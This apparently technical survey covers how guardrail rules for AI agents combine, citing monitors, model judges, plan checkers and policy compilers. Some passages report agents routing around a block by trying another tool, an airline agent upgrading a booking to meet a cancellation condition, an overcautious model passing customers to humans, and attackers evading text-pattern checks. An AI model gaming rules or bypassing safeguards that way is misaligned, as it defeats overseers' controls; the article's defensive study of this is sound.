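| Irrelevant | The action runs | Reading a file, under a policy about email |
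| OK | The action runs, and the policy can update its records | An email to a client |
| Insert | Another action runs, then the policy considers the original again | Archiving a file before sending it |
| Replace | The program receives a value from the policy instead of running the action | A saved copy of a web page |
| Exception | The action doesn't run, and the program is told so | An email to a stranger |
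| Halt | The program stops | An attempt to change the monitor |

Policies in Polymer only make suggestions, because another policy may overrule them. Polymer therefore splits each policy into parts. A `query` method returns the suggestion and should change nothing, and an `accept` method runs only when the monitor is about to follow the suggestion. The limit of 20 emails an hour would count emails in `accept`, so an email that another policy had blocked wouldn't count towards the 20, wherever the limit came in the list.

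### What goes wrong when policies edit actions

Polymer's most common way of combining two policies is a combinator called `Conjunction`. If neither policy suggests an insertion, it picks the more restrictive suggestion:

Irrelevant < OK < Replace < Exception < Halt

This extends deny-overrides to monitors that can edit, with one special case. If two policies return different replacements, neither is more restrictive than the other, so `Conjunction` refuses the action by raising an exception. With Docker's transformation hooks, each hook instead edits the result of the one before, so both edits can take effect, but the outcome may depend on the order in which the hooks are listed.

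Insertions are harder to handle. `Conjunction` runs the first policy's insertions before the second's, and the monitor also checks the inserted actions. This check is sensible because an inserted action could itself break a policy, but it lets one policy's insertion change the other's verdict.

Suppose one policy compares every outgoing email with the salary file, and inserts a call that reads the file each time. Another is the two-state automaton from earlier, which blocks outside email once something has read the salary file. Either policy alone would let the assistant email Harlow about lunch. Together, they block the email:

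1. The assistant requests the email. The automaton suggests OK, and the comparison policy suggests inserting a read of the salary file.
2. The monitor runs the read. The automaton moves to the state "salary file read".
3. The monitor queries both policies about the email again, and the automaton now suggests halting.

Swapping the two policies makes no difference, because `Conjunction` carries out the insertion in either order.

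A policy can also trigger itself. If it responds to every email by inserting a second email to an archive, the monitor checks the second email, the policy inserts a third, and the original never goes out.

For such loops, Bauer and colleagues propose a `Filter`, which hides chosen actions from a policy. The firm could use one to hide the comparison policy's reads from the automaton. But the filter would disable the protection it was meant to repair if it hid anything else, or if the comparison caused the salaries to reach the model.

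Polymer's library has other combinators for cases where the most restrictive suggestion isn't the right one:

- `Dominates` follows the first policy if it considers the action relevant, and otherwise the second. It works much like first match, so order matters unless the policies cover different actions.
- `TryWith` follows the first policy if it suggests Irrelevant, OK or Insert, and otherwise leaves the decision to the second. Bauer and colleagues use it to join a policy that allows only web connections with one that allows only email connections, so that the program can make both kinds.
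- A selector enforces exactly one of its policies. For example, it can apply a lighter policy to programs with a valid digital signature.
- `Audit` records a policy's suggestions and the program's actions without altering the suggestions.

They combined these into a policy of about 1,800 lines for email programs. Among other things, it asks the user to confirm the recipients of outgoing mail, sends a blind copy to a backup address, and adds contact details to the text. They tested it extensively on Pooka, an email client of about 50,000 lines, without changing the client's code, and report that users would rarely notice the delay it adds.

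This is good evidence that many editing policies can work together when one team designs the hierarchy. Bauer and colleagues also proved that the core of the language is type-safe, which protects the monitor from the program it watches. The proof doesn't show that a combined policy behaves as intended. Their earlier paper, *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, addresses that problem more directly, with a type system meant to keep composed monitors from interfering with one another.

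## How do rules that work alone fail together?

The two Polymer policies blocked a harmless email because one inserted an action that triggered the other. Rules that only allow or deny calls can also fail in combination, even when each passes its own tests.

### False blocks add up

Suppose the firm puts ten checks on `send_email`, and each one wrongly stops 2% of harmless emails. Under deny-overrides, an email goes out only if all ten allow it. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless emails that at least one check stops is

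1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

where f is each check's rate of false blocks and n is the number of checks. An administrator who tests the checks one at a time gets ten scores of 98% and may not expect almost one harmless email in five to fail.

The formula also applies to one check that runs many times. If a check wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless tool calls, and a harmless task takes 200 calls, the check interrupts about 18% of such tasks (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

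Real checks often overlap. If ten checks each stop 2% of emails, the total stopped can range from 2%, when they all stop the same emails, to 20%, when no two stop the same email. Assuming the checks are independent therefore gives a figure close to the worst case.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage model judge designed to reduce false blocks. The first stage is fast, outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage evaluates the call again with written reasoning, and the software blocks the call only if this stage also flags it.

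| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Requiring both stages to agree before blocking an action reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The reduction is still large for long tasks. If errors were independent across calls, a task with 100 harmless calls would almost certainly have at least one blocked by the fast stage alone, compared with a 33% chance with both stages.

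Claude Code also keeps n low because it doesn't send file reads and edits inside the project folder to the judge. When the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else, so a false block usually causes one retry instead of ending the task.

### Missed violations multiply down only if checks err independently

The usual argument for adding checks is that a violation gets through only if every check misses it. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1%, if their errors were independent. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂,

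P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the checks err independently, and a positive value means they tend to miss the same violations.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 1,119 written descriptions of agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models).

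| Pair of checks | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The two judges together missed almost five times as many violations as independence predicts, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. For the patterns and the judge, φ was close to zero. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent checks:

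n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates. By this measure, the two judges are worth about 1.3 checks, and the patterns with one judge are worth about 2.1.

A check's score by itself can therefore be a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules caught no violations that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of violations by itself, yet it caught two or three that each panel had missed.

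The judges' errors overlap partly because some violations are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation to this difficulty, depending on the method, and can't say what causes the rest. Similar models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A firm that adds a stronger second judge may therefore gain less than it expects.

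Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the text patterns can word an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of violations in a collection from an unfamiliar field. Extra layers may add little protection against attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested four pairs of defences against jailbreaks and found that no pair let fewer attacks through than the stronger defence in that pair did alone.

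For the office assistant, code that checks the recipient against a list and a judge that reads the email's text would probably complement each other better than two judges reading the same text.

### Rules that leave no way to finish

Suppose the firm adds two sensible rules:

- Before emailing a client, the assistant must look up the client's current address on the client's website.
- Once the assistant has opened an internal file, it may not fetch web pages, because a page request can carry data out.

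An employee asks the assistant to send Harlow the March report. The assistant can comply with both rules if it looks up the address, then reads the report, then sends the email. If it reads the report first, it can no longer fetch the page with the address, so it can't send the email.

Now suppose the web addresses of the firm's clients are in an internal file. The assistant has to open that file to find Harlow's website, but after opening it, the assistant is no longer allowed to visit the website, so no order of calls works. Only a change to the rules can fix this, and software can sometimes find such conflicts in advance. Labels that spread too far can also leave an agent unable to finish its task.

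When a permitted route exists, the agent can avoid the dead end by planning before it acts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks such a plan before the first tool call.

1. During setup, a model translates the company's policy into formal rules and describes what each tool requires and guarantees. People check and correct the result. The system also stores ready-made plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation.
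2. For each request, a model writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving from one to the next.
3. A program called Dafny, which checks proofs about software, tests whether every call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible run complies with the rules.
4. If a test fails, the model receives an explanation and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main experiment. If the plan still fails, Soteria uses the version that passed the most checks.
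5. As the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the rules. The agent may depart from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the remaining steps to find a permitted way forward.

To show that a plan can't get stuck at a step, Dafny has to prove

what is known at that step ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

where each g is the condition on one way out. In the paper's cancellation plan, one branch covers bookings up to 24 hours old and the other covers older ones, so every booking has a way out. If the model had written "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would be stuck, and Dafny would reject the plan.

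The test guarantees that the plan always ends, but the plan may end in a refusal, without giving the customer what they asked for.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with an agent that had no guardrails and with three guardrail systems: AgentSpec, a model judge built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions as the agent runs. The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other four set-ups.

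| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best alternative | Shop: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% |

The experiment covered 207 tasks, including a third set that mostly involved work on files and documents. Soteria's average success rate was 46.9%, 1.7 times the 27.5% average of the best alternatives. It also had no violations, which is expected because its monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used for scoring.

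Blocking a bad call doesn't help much if the agent then fails to find the right one. In the shop, the agent with no guardrail was the best alternative for three of the four models. All three guardrail systems reduced the number of tasks those models completed without a violation.

Soteria's headline results are weaker evidence for checking plans in advance than they appear. He and colleagues added its parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying a previously unchecked plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Adding the ready-made procedures brought the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Most of the gain therefore came from having both a plan and a monitor.

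Opus's large gain in the shop also had more to do with excessive caution than with conflicting rules. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make.

In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Soteria also cost roughly 2 to 7 times as much per airline task as an agent without guardrails, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, it cost less than the agent without guardrails.

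### When a blocked agent tries another tool

Soteria encourages a blocked agent to look for another way to do its task, but the agent may find a way around the rule rather than an acceptable alternative. The log shows a denial followed by a different call either way. The two cases differ in whether the new call has the effect that the rule was meant to prevent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode judge blocked the second attempt and prompted the user for a decision. No attacker was involved, and the original upload was harmless.

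The office assistant could do something similar if a rule on `send_email` stops it from sending the salary file to a client, because `fetch_url` and `run_shell` can also send data outside the firm. The firm could write a separate rule for each tool, but it would have to think of every way the data could get out. A rule that names the effect, such as "no call may move salary data outside the firm", covers every tool. The software still has to identify which calls have that effect, and ChainCaps does this using its description of each tool.

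An agent can also use one tool to satisfy a condition on using another. In an unguarded run on the airline desk described by He and colleagues, a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The policy allows customers to cancel business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit.

Even Soteria's published rule may not close this gap. It accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class cabin, so an agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again and meet that condition. A safer rule would check the cabin class from before the agent made any changes.

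*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses workarounds with both instructions and enforced rules. SHE has a system prompt, a list of safety rules, a record of difficult past cases and a policy for tools. The prompt includes an instruction for when something blocks an action: "do not retry it through another tool or route". A model studies the agent's failures and proposes changes to these four parts. SHE keeps a change only if safety improves and the agent's usefulness doesn't fall.

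In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on their phone. The agent searched for apps, opened the app store and tried to install one. A general rule blocked the installation, but only after the agent had done most of the steps leading up to it. SHE then added a rule against acquiring apps for the user, which covers downloading, buying and installing. The agent may still recommend apps and direct the user to the official store.

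The researchers revised SHE using 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a test of unsafe agent behaviour, and evaluated it on another 185. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Safety instructions only | 28.5% | 37.8% | 44.5% |
| SafeHarness, an earlier system | 17.1% | 42.8% | 31.6% |
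| SHE before revision | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| SHE after revision | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |

These results support the whole system, but Qu and colleagues didn't test the instruction about other routes by itself. When they replaced the revised prompt with the original one, the attack success rate rose from 5.5% to 7.0%, but any of the differences between the prompts could have caused this. GPT-5.5 also both proposed the revisions and judged the results, so it may have favoured behaviour it had recommended. Reassuringly, the revisions also helped on AgentHarm, a separate test that GPT-4o judged, where they cut the average harm score from 19.8% to 9.8%.

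Anthropic gives Claude a similar instruction after a denial and adds a limit in code. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If nobody is there to answer, it ends the session. The limit stops an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but an agent that finds an unguarded route on its second attempt never reaches it.

### Exceptions and conditions

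Company rules often modify one another. A firm might keep salary data inside the company, make an exception for its accountant, and require a manager's approval if the accountant's email has an attachment. A judge that interprets each rule correctly could still combine them wrongly.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the judge has to list every rule the conversation breaks.

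- **L0** has separate rules, about 16 per policy.
- **L1** adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. These policies average about 29 rules.
- **L2** expresses similar rules in an invented framework with its own terms, which the judge has to learn from the policy. These policies average 33 rules.

The table shows how often four of the judges listed exactly the right rules. The fourth is a smaller model designed to apply policies that its users write.

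| Judge | L0 | L1 | L1, if only length mattered | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 33% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 38% | 13.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 32% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 18% | 0.2% |

The column on length is a rough estimate that isn't in the paper. If a judge gets each rule right independently with probability a, it gets all n rules right with probability aⁿ. GPT-5.5's 54.0% on 16 rules implies an accuracy of about 96% per rule, and the same accuracy on 29 rules would give about 33%. Its fall from L0 to L1 could therefore come entirely from the longer list. The other three fell further than this estimate predicts, so exceptions and conditions probably caused some of their errors.

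At L1, most models' mistakes came mainly from exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase seemed to match it, even though the context ruled it out. For example, a judge might excuse an email about salaries because it mentions the accountant, even though the recipient is someone else.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in auto mode, with real tool calls. In most of the missed dangerous actions it examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

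SafePyramid's scores are harsher than a firm's own results would be, because a typical conversation breaks about six rules and a judge that misses any of them fails the whole case, whereas a judge has to recognise only one violation to block an email. Models also wrote the conversations and most of the labels, though experts agreed with over 90% of a sample.

Zhang and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, the judge considered one rule at a time, together with the relevant parts of the policy. This raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's L1 score from 2.0% to 42.3% and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%, but it lowered GPT-5.5's L0 score from 54.0% to 47.8%. It also needs many more model calls, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

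More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly at L1 and L2. Running Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, where it could work through the policy in steps, raised its L1 score from 33.3% to 41.1% on a smaller set of cases.

The firm can apply the first remedy when it writes its policy, by putting each exception in the same sentence as the rule it modifies. It can also have ordinary code check the recipient and the attachment, so the judge only has to decide whether the text contains salary data.

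### Too many approval prompts

Rules that send doubtful cases to a person can also require many more approvals together than any one does alone. If three such rules each apply independently to 20% of emails, about 49% of emails (1 − 0.8³) need approval. Someone who sends 40 emails a day would get about 20 prompts.

Anthropic says users have "approval fatigue" when they stop paying close attention to permission prompts. It first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

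An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
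| Auto mode's judge | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge alone would have let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers blocked only six of those. Even if either the tester or the judge could have stopped a command, 110 would still have gone through.

Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own files, although the decline over a session would still be a concern.

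People also remove the rules that interrupt them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An administrator who adds one more approval rule may therefore end up with fewer working checks.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. The office assistant could show an employee one plan, "read the March report and email it to Harlow", and ask again only before doing something the plan doesn't cover.

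## Can conflicts between rules be found before an agent runs?

A combining rule resolves a conflict between two rules when a call matches both, but by then there is no time to ask the firm which rule should win. If the rules have precise conditions, software can find many of these conflicts before the agent runs.

### Conflicts, dead rules and gaps

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions on at least one possible event. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, call the set of events that match a rule its scope. Rules r and r′, with decisions d and d′, conflict if

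d ≠ d′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

A witness to the conflict consists of the two rules and an event that matches both.

A conflict isn't always a mistake, because the combining rule may settle it the way the firm wants. But deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first match all give the same decision on any call that a rule covers if the policy has only permissions and denials and no conflicts between them.

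Two other faults can look similar but need different repairs:

- A **dead rule** can never take effect. Its condition may contradict itself, or a rule that takes precedence may already cover every call it matches. In the latter case, the rule is shadowed.
- A **coverage gap** is a possible call that no rule matches, so the default decides.

These ideas are older than AI agents. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, credit the standard classification to Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed's 2004 work on firewalls, which filter network traffic using an ordered list of rules. Al-Shaer and Hamed identified four anomalies: shadowing, redundancy (two rules have equivalent conditions), generalization (one condition is a broader version of another) and correlation (two conditions overlap, but neither contains the other). A rule about emails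 to Harlow and a rule about emails with attachments are correlated.

### Searching for a disagreement

Suppose the firm's software describes each email with two fields. The recipient is staff, a client, a stranger or unknown, and the attachment is none, ordinary, salary or unknown. The firm has a permission and a ban:

- Allow `send_email` if the recipient is in {staff, client}.
- Deny `send_email` if the recipient is not in {staff} and the attachment is in {salary}.

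A solver looks for an email that satisfies both conditions. With conditions this simple, it can take one field at a time and keep the values that both rules accept:

recipient: {staff, client} ∩ {client, stranger, unknown} = {client}

attachment: {none, ordinary, salary, unknown} ∩ {salary} = {salary}

Neither result is empty, so an email to a client with the salary file attached matches both rules. If either result had been empty, no email could have matched both. The table shows all 16 combinations.

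| Recipient | No attachment | Ordinary | Salary | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Client | Allow | Allow | **Conflict** | Allow |
| Stranger | No rule | No rule | Deny | No rule |
| Unknown | No rule | No rule | Deny | No rule |

The firm could remove the conflict by adding "and the attachment is not in {salary}" to the permission. The solver would then find no conflicts, but the assistant could still email a client an attachment that the software had failed to identify, which might be the salary file. Excluding unknown attachments as well would prevent this, but would leave 9 of the 16 combinations without a rule, including sending the salary file to a member of staff.

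The same kind of search finds dead rules and gaps.

| Problem | What the solver looks for | The problem exists if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | An event that matches a permission and a ban | An event |
| Contradictory condition | An event that matches the rule | Nothing |
| Shadowed rule | An event that matches the rule but no rule that takes precedence | Nothing |
| Coverage gap | An event that matches no rule | An event |

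Conditions with number ranges, such as "refunds above $75", need a more general solver like Z3, which Agent-C uses. Yu and colleagues describe other agent systems with similar checks. Progent uses a solver to find overlapping conditions, and another system runs Cedar's analyzer, which can detect conflicting policies.

None of these searches can determine what the firm meant. Likewise, the proofs for Tether cover how its policies combine, but not whether the policies are right.

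### Checking rules that change

A firm can check a fixed policy for conflicts once, but agents run into situations that nobody planned for. Nguyen and colleagues' system, VEPA, revises its policy as it runs and checks each revision for conflicts.

1. A small language model converts each action into a typed event, a record with fixed fields for things like the recipient, the data, the tool and the authorization. Each field has a fixed list of values, including "unknown".
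2. The active rules allow or refuse the event. If no rule matches, the policy abstains, and a model judge can decide instead.
3. After each round, VEPA receives the correct decisions for some of the events. A stronger model proposes changes to the policy, and can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. Ordinary code checks each proposed policy. It rejects malformed rules, and for every pair of rules with opposite decisions, it searches for an event that matches both. If it finds one, it rejects the proposal and returns the witness to the model, which can use it to avoid the same conflict in later proposals.
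5. VEPA tries up to 30 proposals. From those that pass, it selects one that balances fixing recent mistakes against preserving decisions that were already correct.
6. A new rule stays inactive until enough labelled events support it.

The last step matters because a rule can be consistent with all the others and still reflect a coincidence in a few examples. If s events support a rule and none contradict it, VEPA's median estimate of the rule's error rate is

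1 − 2^(−1/(s + 1))

With no contradictions, the median estimate of a rule's error rate falls below the 5% limit at 13 supporting events. With one contradiction, the rule needs about 32 supporting events, and with two, about 51. By VEPA's own estimate, a rule that has just become active still has almost a 50% chance of a true error rate above 5%, because the true rate is as likely to be above the median as below it. The supporting events can also include the ones that prompted the rule, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic.

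The test of VEPA used 3,293 recorded agent interactions, each labelled safe or unsafe, from three collections. VEPA started with no rules and normally received labels for half the events in each round. The table compares it with LiSA and AGrail, two guardrails that store what they learn as text for a model to apply. F1 is a score from 0 to 1, and both false blocks and missed violations lower it.

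| Test on all three collections mixed together | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| F1 with 10% of the labels flipped | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Previously correct decisions that became wrong | 3.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

The F1 scores count only events that VEPA's active rules covered. VEPA could therefore abstain where it lacked a well-supported rule, and correct answers from the other systems on those events didn't count. In separate tests on each collection, VEPA's rules covered 80% to 89% of new events by the last round. A fairer comparison uses the whole stream, with a model judge handling the events VEPA's rules didn't cover. The combined system still scored highest on that comparison.

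Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, more than removing any other part. Without the verifier, the system also accepted malformed rules, so conflicts may explain only some of the drop. Even with the verifier, F1 was 0.86, so a policy with no conflicts still made many wrong decisions.

VEPA's guarantee also covers only what happens after the language model has filled in the fields. If the model records the salary file as an ordinary attachment, even consistent rules will let it through every time. The policy language cannot properly express rules that span several steps, such as a ban on outside email after the assistant has read a payroll file.

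### Compiling a written policy

VEPA learns rules from labelled events, but most firms already have a written policy. NOMOS, the gate that Yu and colleagues tested on the airline's service desk, gets its rules from a compiler with four stages:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed vocabulary and to the tools it governs. NOMOS repeats this five times because the output varies.
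3. Code repairs or rejects defective candidates, then keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
4. Code writes the surviving rules to a file, along with the original clauses.

A NOMOS rule blocks a call either while its condition holds ("basic economy flights cannot be modified") or until it holds ("the user has confirmed"). Rules can only block, so no two can give opposite decisions. The main risk is a rule that blocks permanently or can't work at all, so most of the checks are for such rules.

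| Defect | What NOMOS does | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Removes that tool from the rule | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for a read-only lookup | Limits the rule to tools that change something | 5 | 0 |
| The condition uses an argument the tool doesn't have | Removes that tool, and rejects the rule if none is left | 8 | 1 |
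| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the rule | Rejects the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule applies to all tools when it should name some | Rejects the rule | 11 | 2 |
| Too few of the five runs produced the rule | Rejects the rule | 3 | 1 |

Ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop. Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the repeated runs. NOMOS rejected 27 candidates for the airline and 3 for the shop.

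Yu and colleagues measured the checks' effect by running them on a separate batch of candidates and then turning them off. Without checks, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 could not function, while every rule that remained with all the checks on could function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so a better model may not remove the need for checking.

The checks compare the rule with the list of tools and with two tables, without using a solver or language model. The tables record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition uses. Because people write these tables, errors in them can undermine the checks, as with ChainCaps' tool descriptions. ToolGuard instead tests its generated code on example requests.

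NOMOS checks whether two rules require contradictory states for the same tool, but it looks for deadlocks one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules that each blocked a tool needed to satisfy the other, and the gate loaded the file without a warning. The office assistant would have this problem if one rule allowed `fetch_url` only after `read_file` and another allowed `read_file` only after `fetch_url`. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they would block both tools permanently.

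A rule can also pass every check and mean the opposite of the policy. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked requests when the bill was overdue. NOMOS detected the error by replaying the rules on recorded runs of an agent without a gate. In the runs that had completed their tasks, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags any rule that would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in such runs. This test needs recordings but no model, and it can miss a rule that is wrong only occasionally.

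In the shop, NOMOS reduced the share of changes that broke the policy from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. Someone has to compare the rules with the written policy to find such gaps, because comparing the rules with one another can't reveal a missing clause. Task success in a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in the shop, though both changes could be due to chance. The airline's gains were clearer when the agent had to succeed in two to four attempts at the same task.

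Yu and colleagues also compared the compiled rules with a set they had written by hand. On recorded airline runs, the handwritten rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. But both sets wrongly blocked passengers with basic economy tickets from changing cabin, which the policy allows if the flights stay the same. Comparing the two sets could not reveal this error because they shared it.

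### When a condition is a score

These checks all assume that a condition is either true or false for a given event. A classifier gives a score instead, and the software treats the condition as true when the score passes a threshold.

Liu and colleagues studied this problem in the Semantic Router DSL, a language for rules that send each request to a suitable AI model. In their example, one rule sends mathematics questions to a mathematics model, and another sends science questions to a science model. The person who wrote the rules meant the two categories not to overlap, but a question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, and the mathematics rule applies because it has a higher priority.

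The paper adds three kinds of conflict to the older ones:

- In a **probable conflict**, both conditions are true for a meaningful share of real inputs.
- In **soft shadowing**, the rule with higher priority usually wins, even when the other condition has a much higher score.
- In a **calibration conflict**, the categories don't overlap on paper, but the classifier gives both a high score near the boundary between them.

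How much a checker can find in advance depends on where the score comes from. Some scores measure the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text as a direction in space. A condition with threshold t is true for any text within an angle of arccos(t) from the centre of its category. Two conditions can therefore both be true if

angle between the centres < arccos(t₁) + arccos(t₂)

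With both thresholds at 0.8, the regions overlap whenever their centres are less than about 74° apart, which means a similarity above 0.28. Even fairly different categories can therefore overlap, though the overlap may not contain any text that someone would write.

For other classifiers, Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out calibration conflicts without knowing what inputs the classifier will receive, though they only sketch a proof. Rules written in prose for a model judge are even harder to check, because they have no defined scope for software to search. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a conflict between such rules may not appear until the judge applies them.

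For embeddings, Liu and colleagues propose making the scores compete. If category i has score sᵢ, its new score is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With T = 0.1 and a third category at 0.31, the formula turns the quantum question's scores into about 0.02 for mathematics, 0.97 for science and 0.003 for the third. (The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, apparently a miscalculation, but science wins either way.) The new scores add up to 1, so no more than one can exceed 1/2. The paper also claims that for k categories, any threshold above 1/k is enough. That is wrong at ordinary temperatures, since scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 would put two of three categories above 1/3.

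This remedy suits a choice between models, where the software needs exactly one answer, but it could be dangerous for a guardrail. Suppose an email to Harlow scores 0.90 for "client correspondence", which the firm allows, and 0.85 for "salary data", which it bans. Rescaling the scores against each other changes them to about 0.62 and 0.38. Only the permission passes a threshold of 0.5, so the salary data goes out. The email belongs to both categories, and deny-overrides applied to the original scores would have blocked it.

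In the same paper, Liu and colleagues suggest a safer method for future work, a decision tree that would make rule authors write a separate branch for inputs in both categories. Rule authors can already test their rules by listing sample requests with the results they expect. The paper reports no measurements of how well any of these methods work.

### Rules learned from past runs

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises existing rules using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules are written in the AgentSpec language and combine predicates such as "reads credentials" or "contacts an outside server".

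1. AutoSpec applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the mistakes, which are unsafe runs the rules missed and safe runs they flagged.
2. A program for inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, looks for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe runs from the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. AutoSpec uses these predicates to build possible edits. It can add a condition or an exception, remove a condition, or add another rule.
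4. It tests each edit on all the labelled runs, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats the process.

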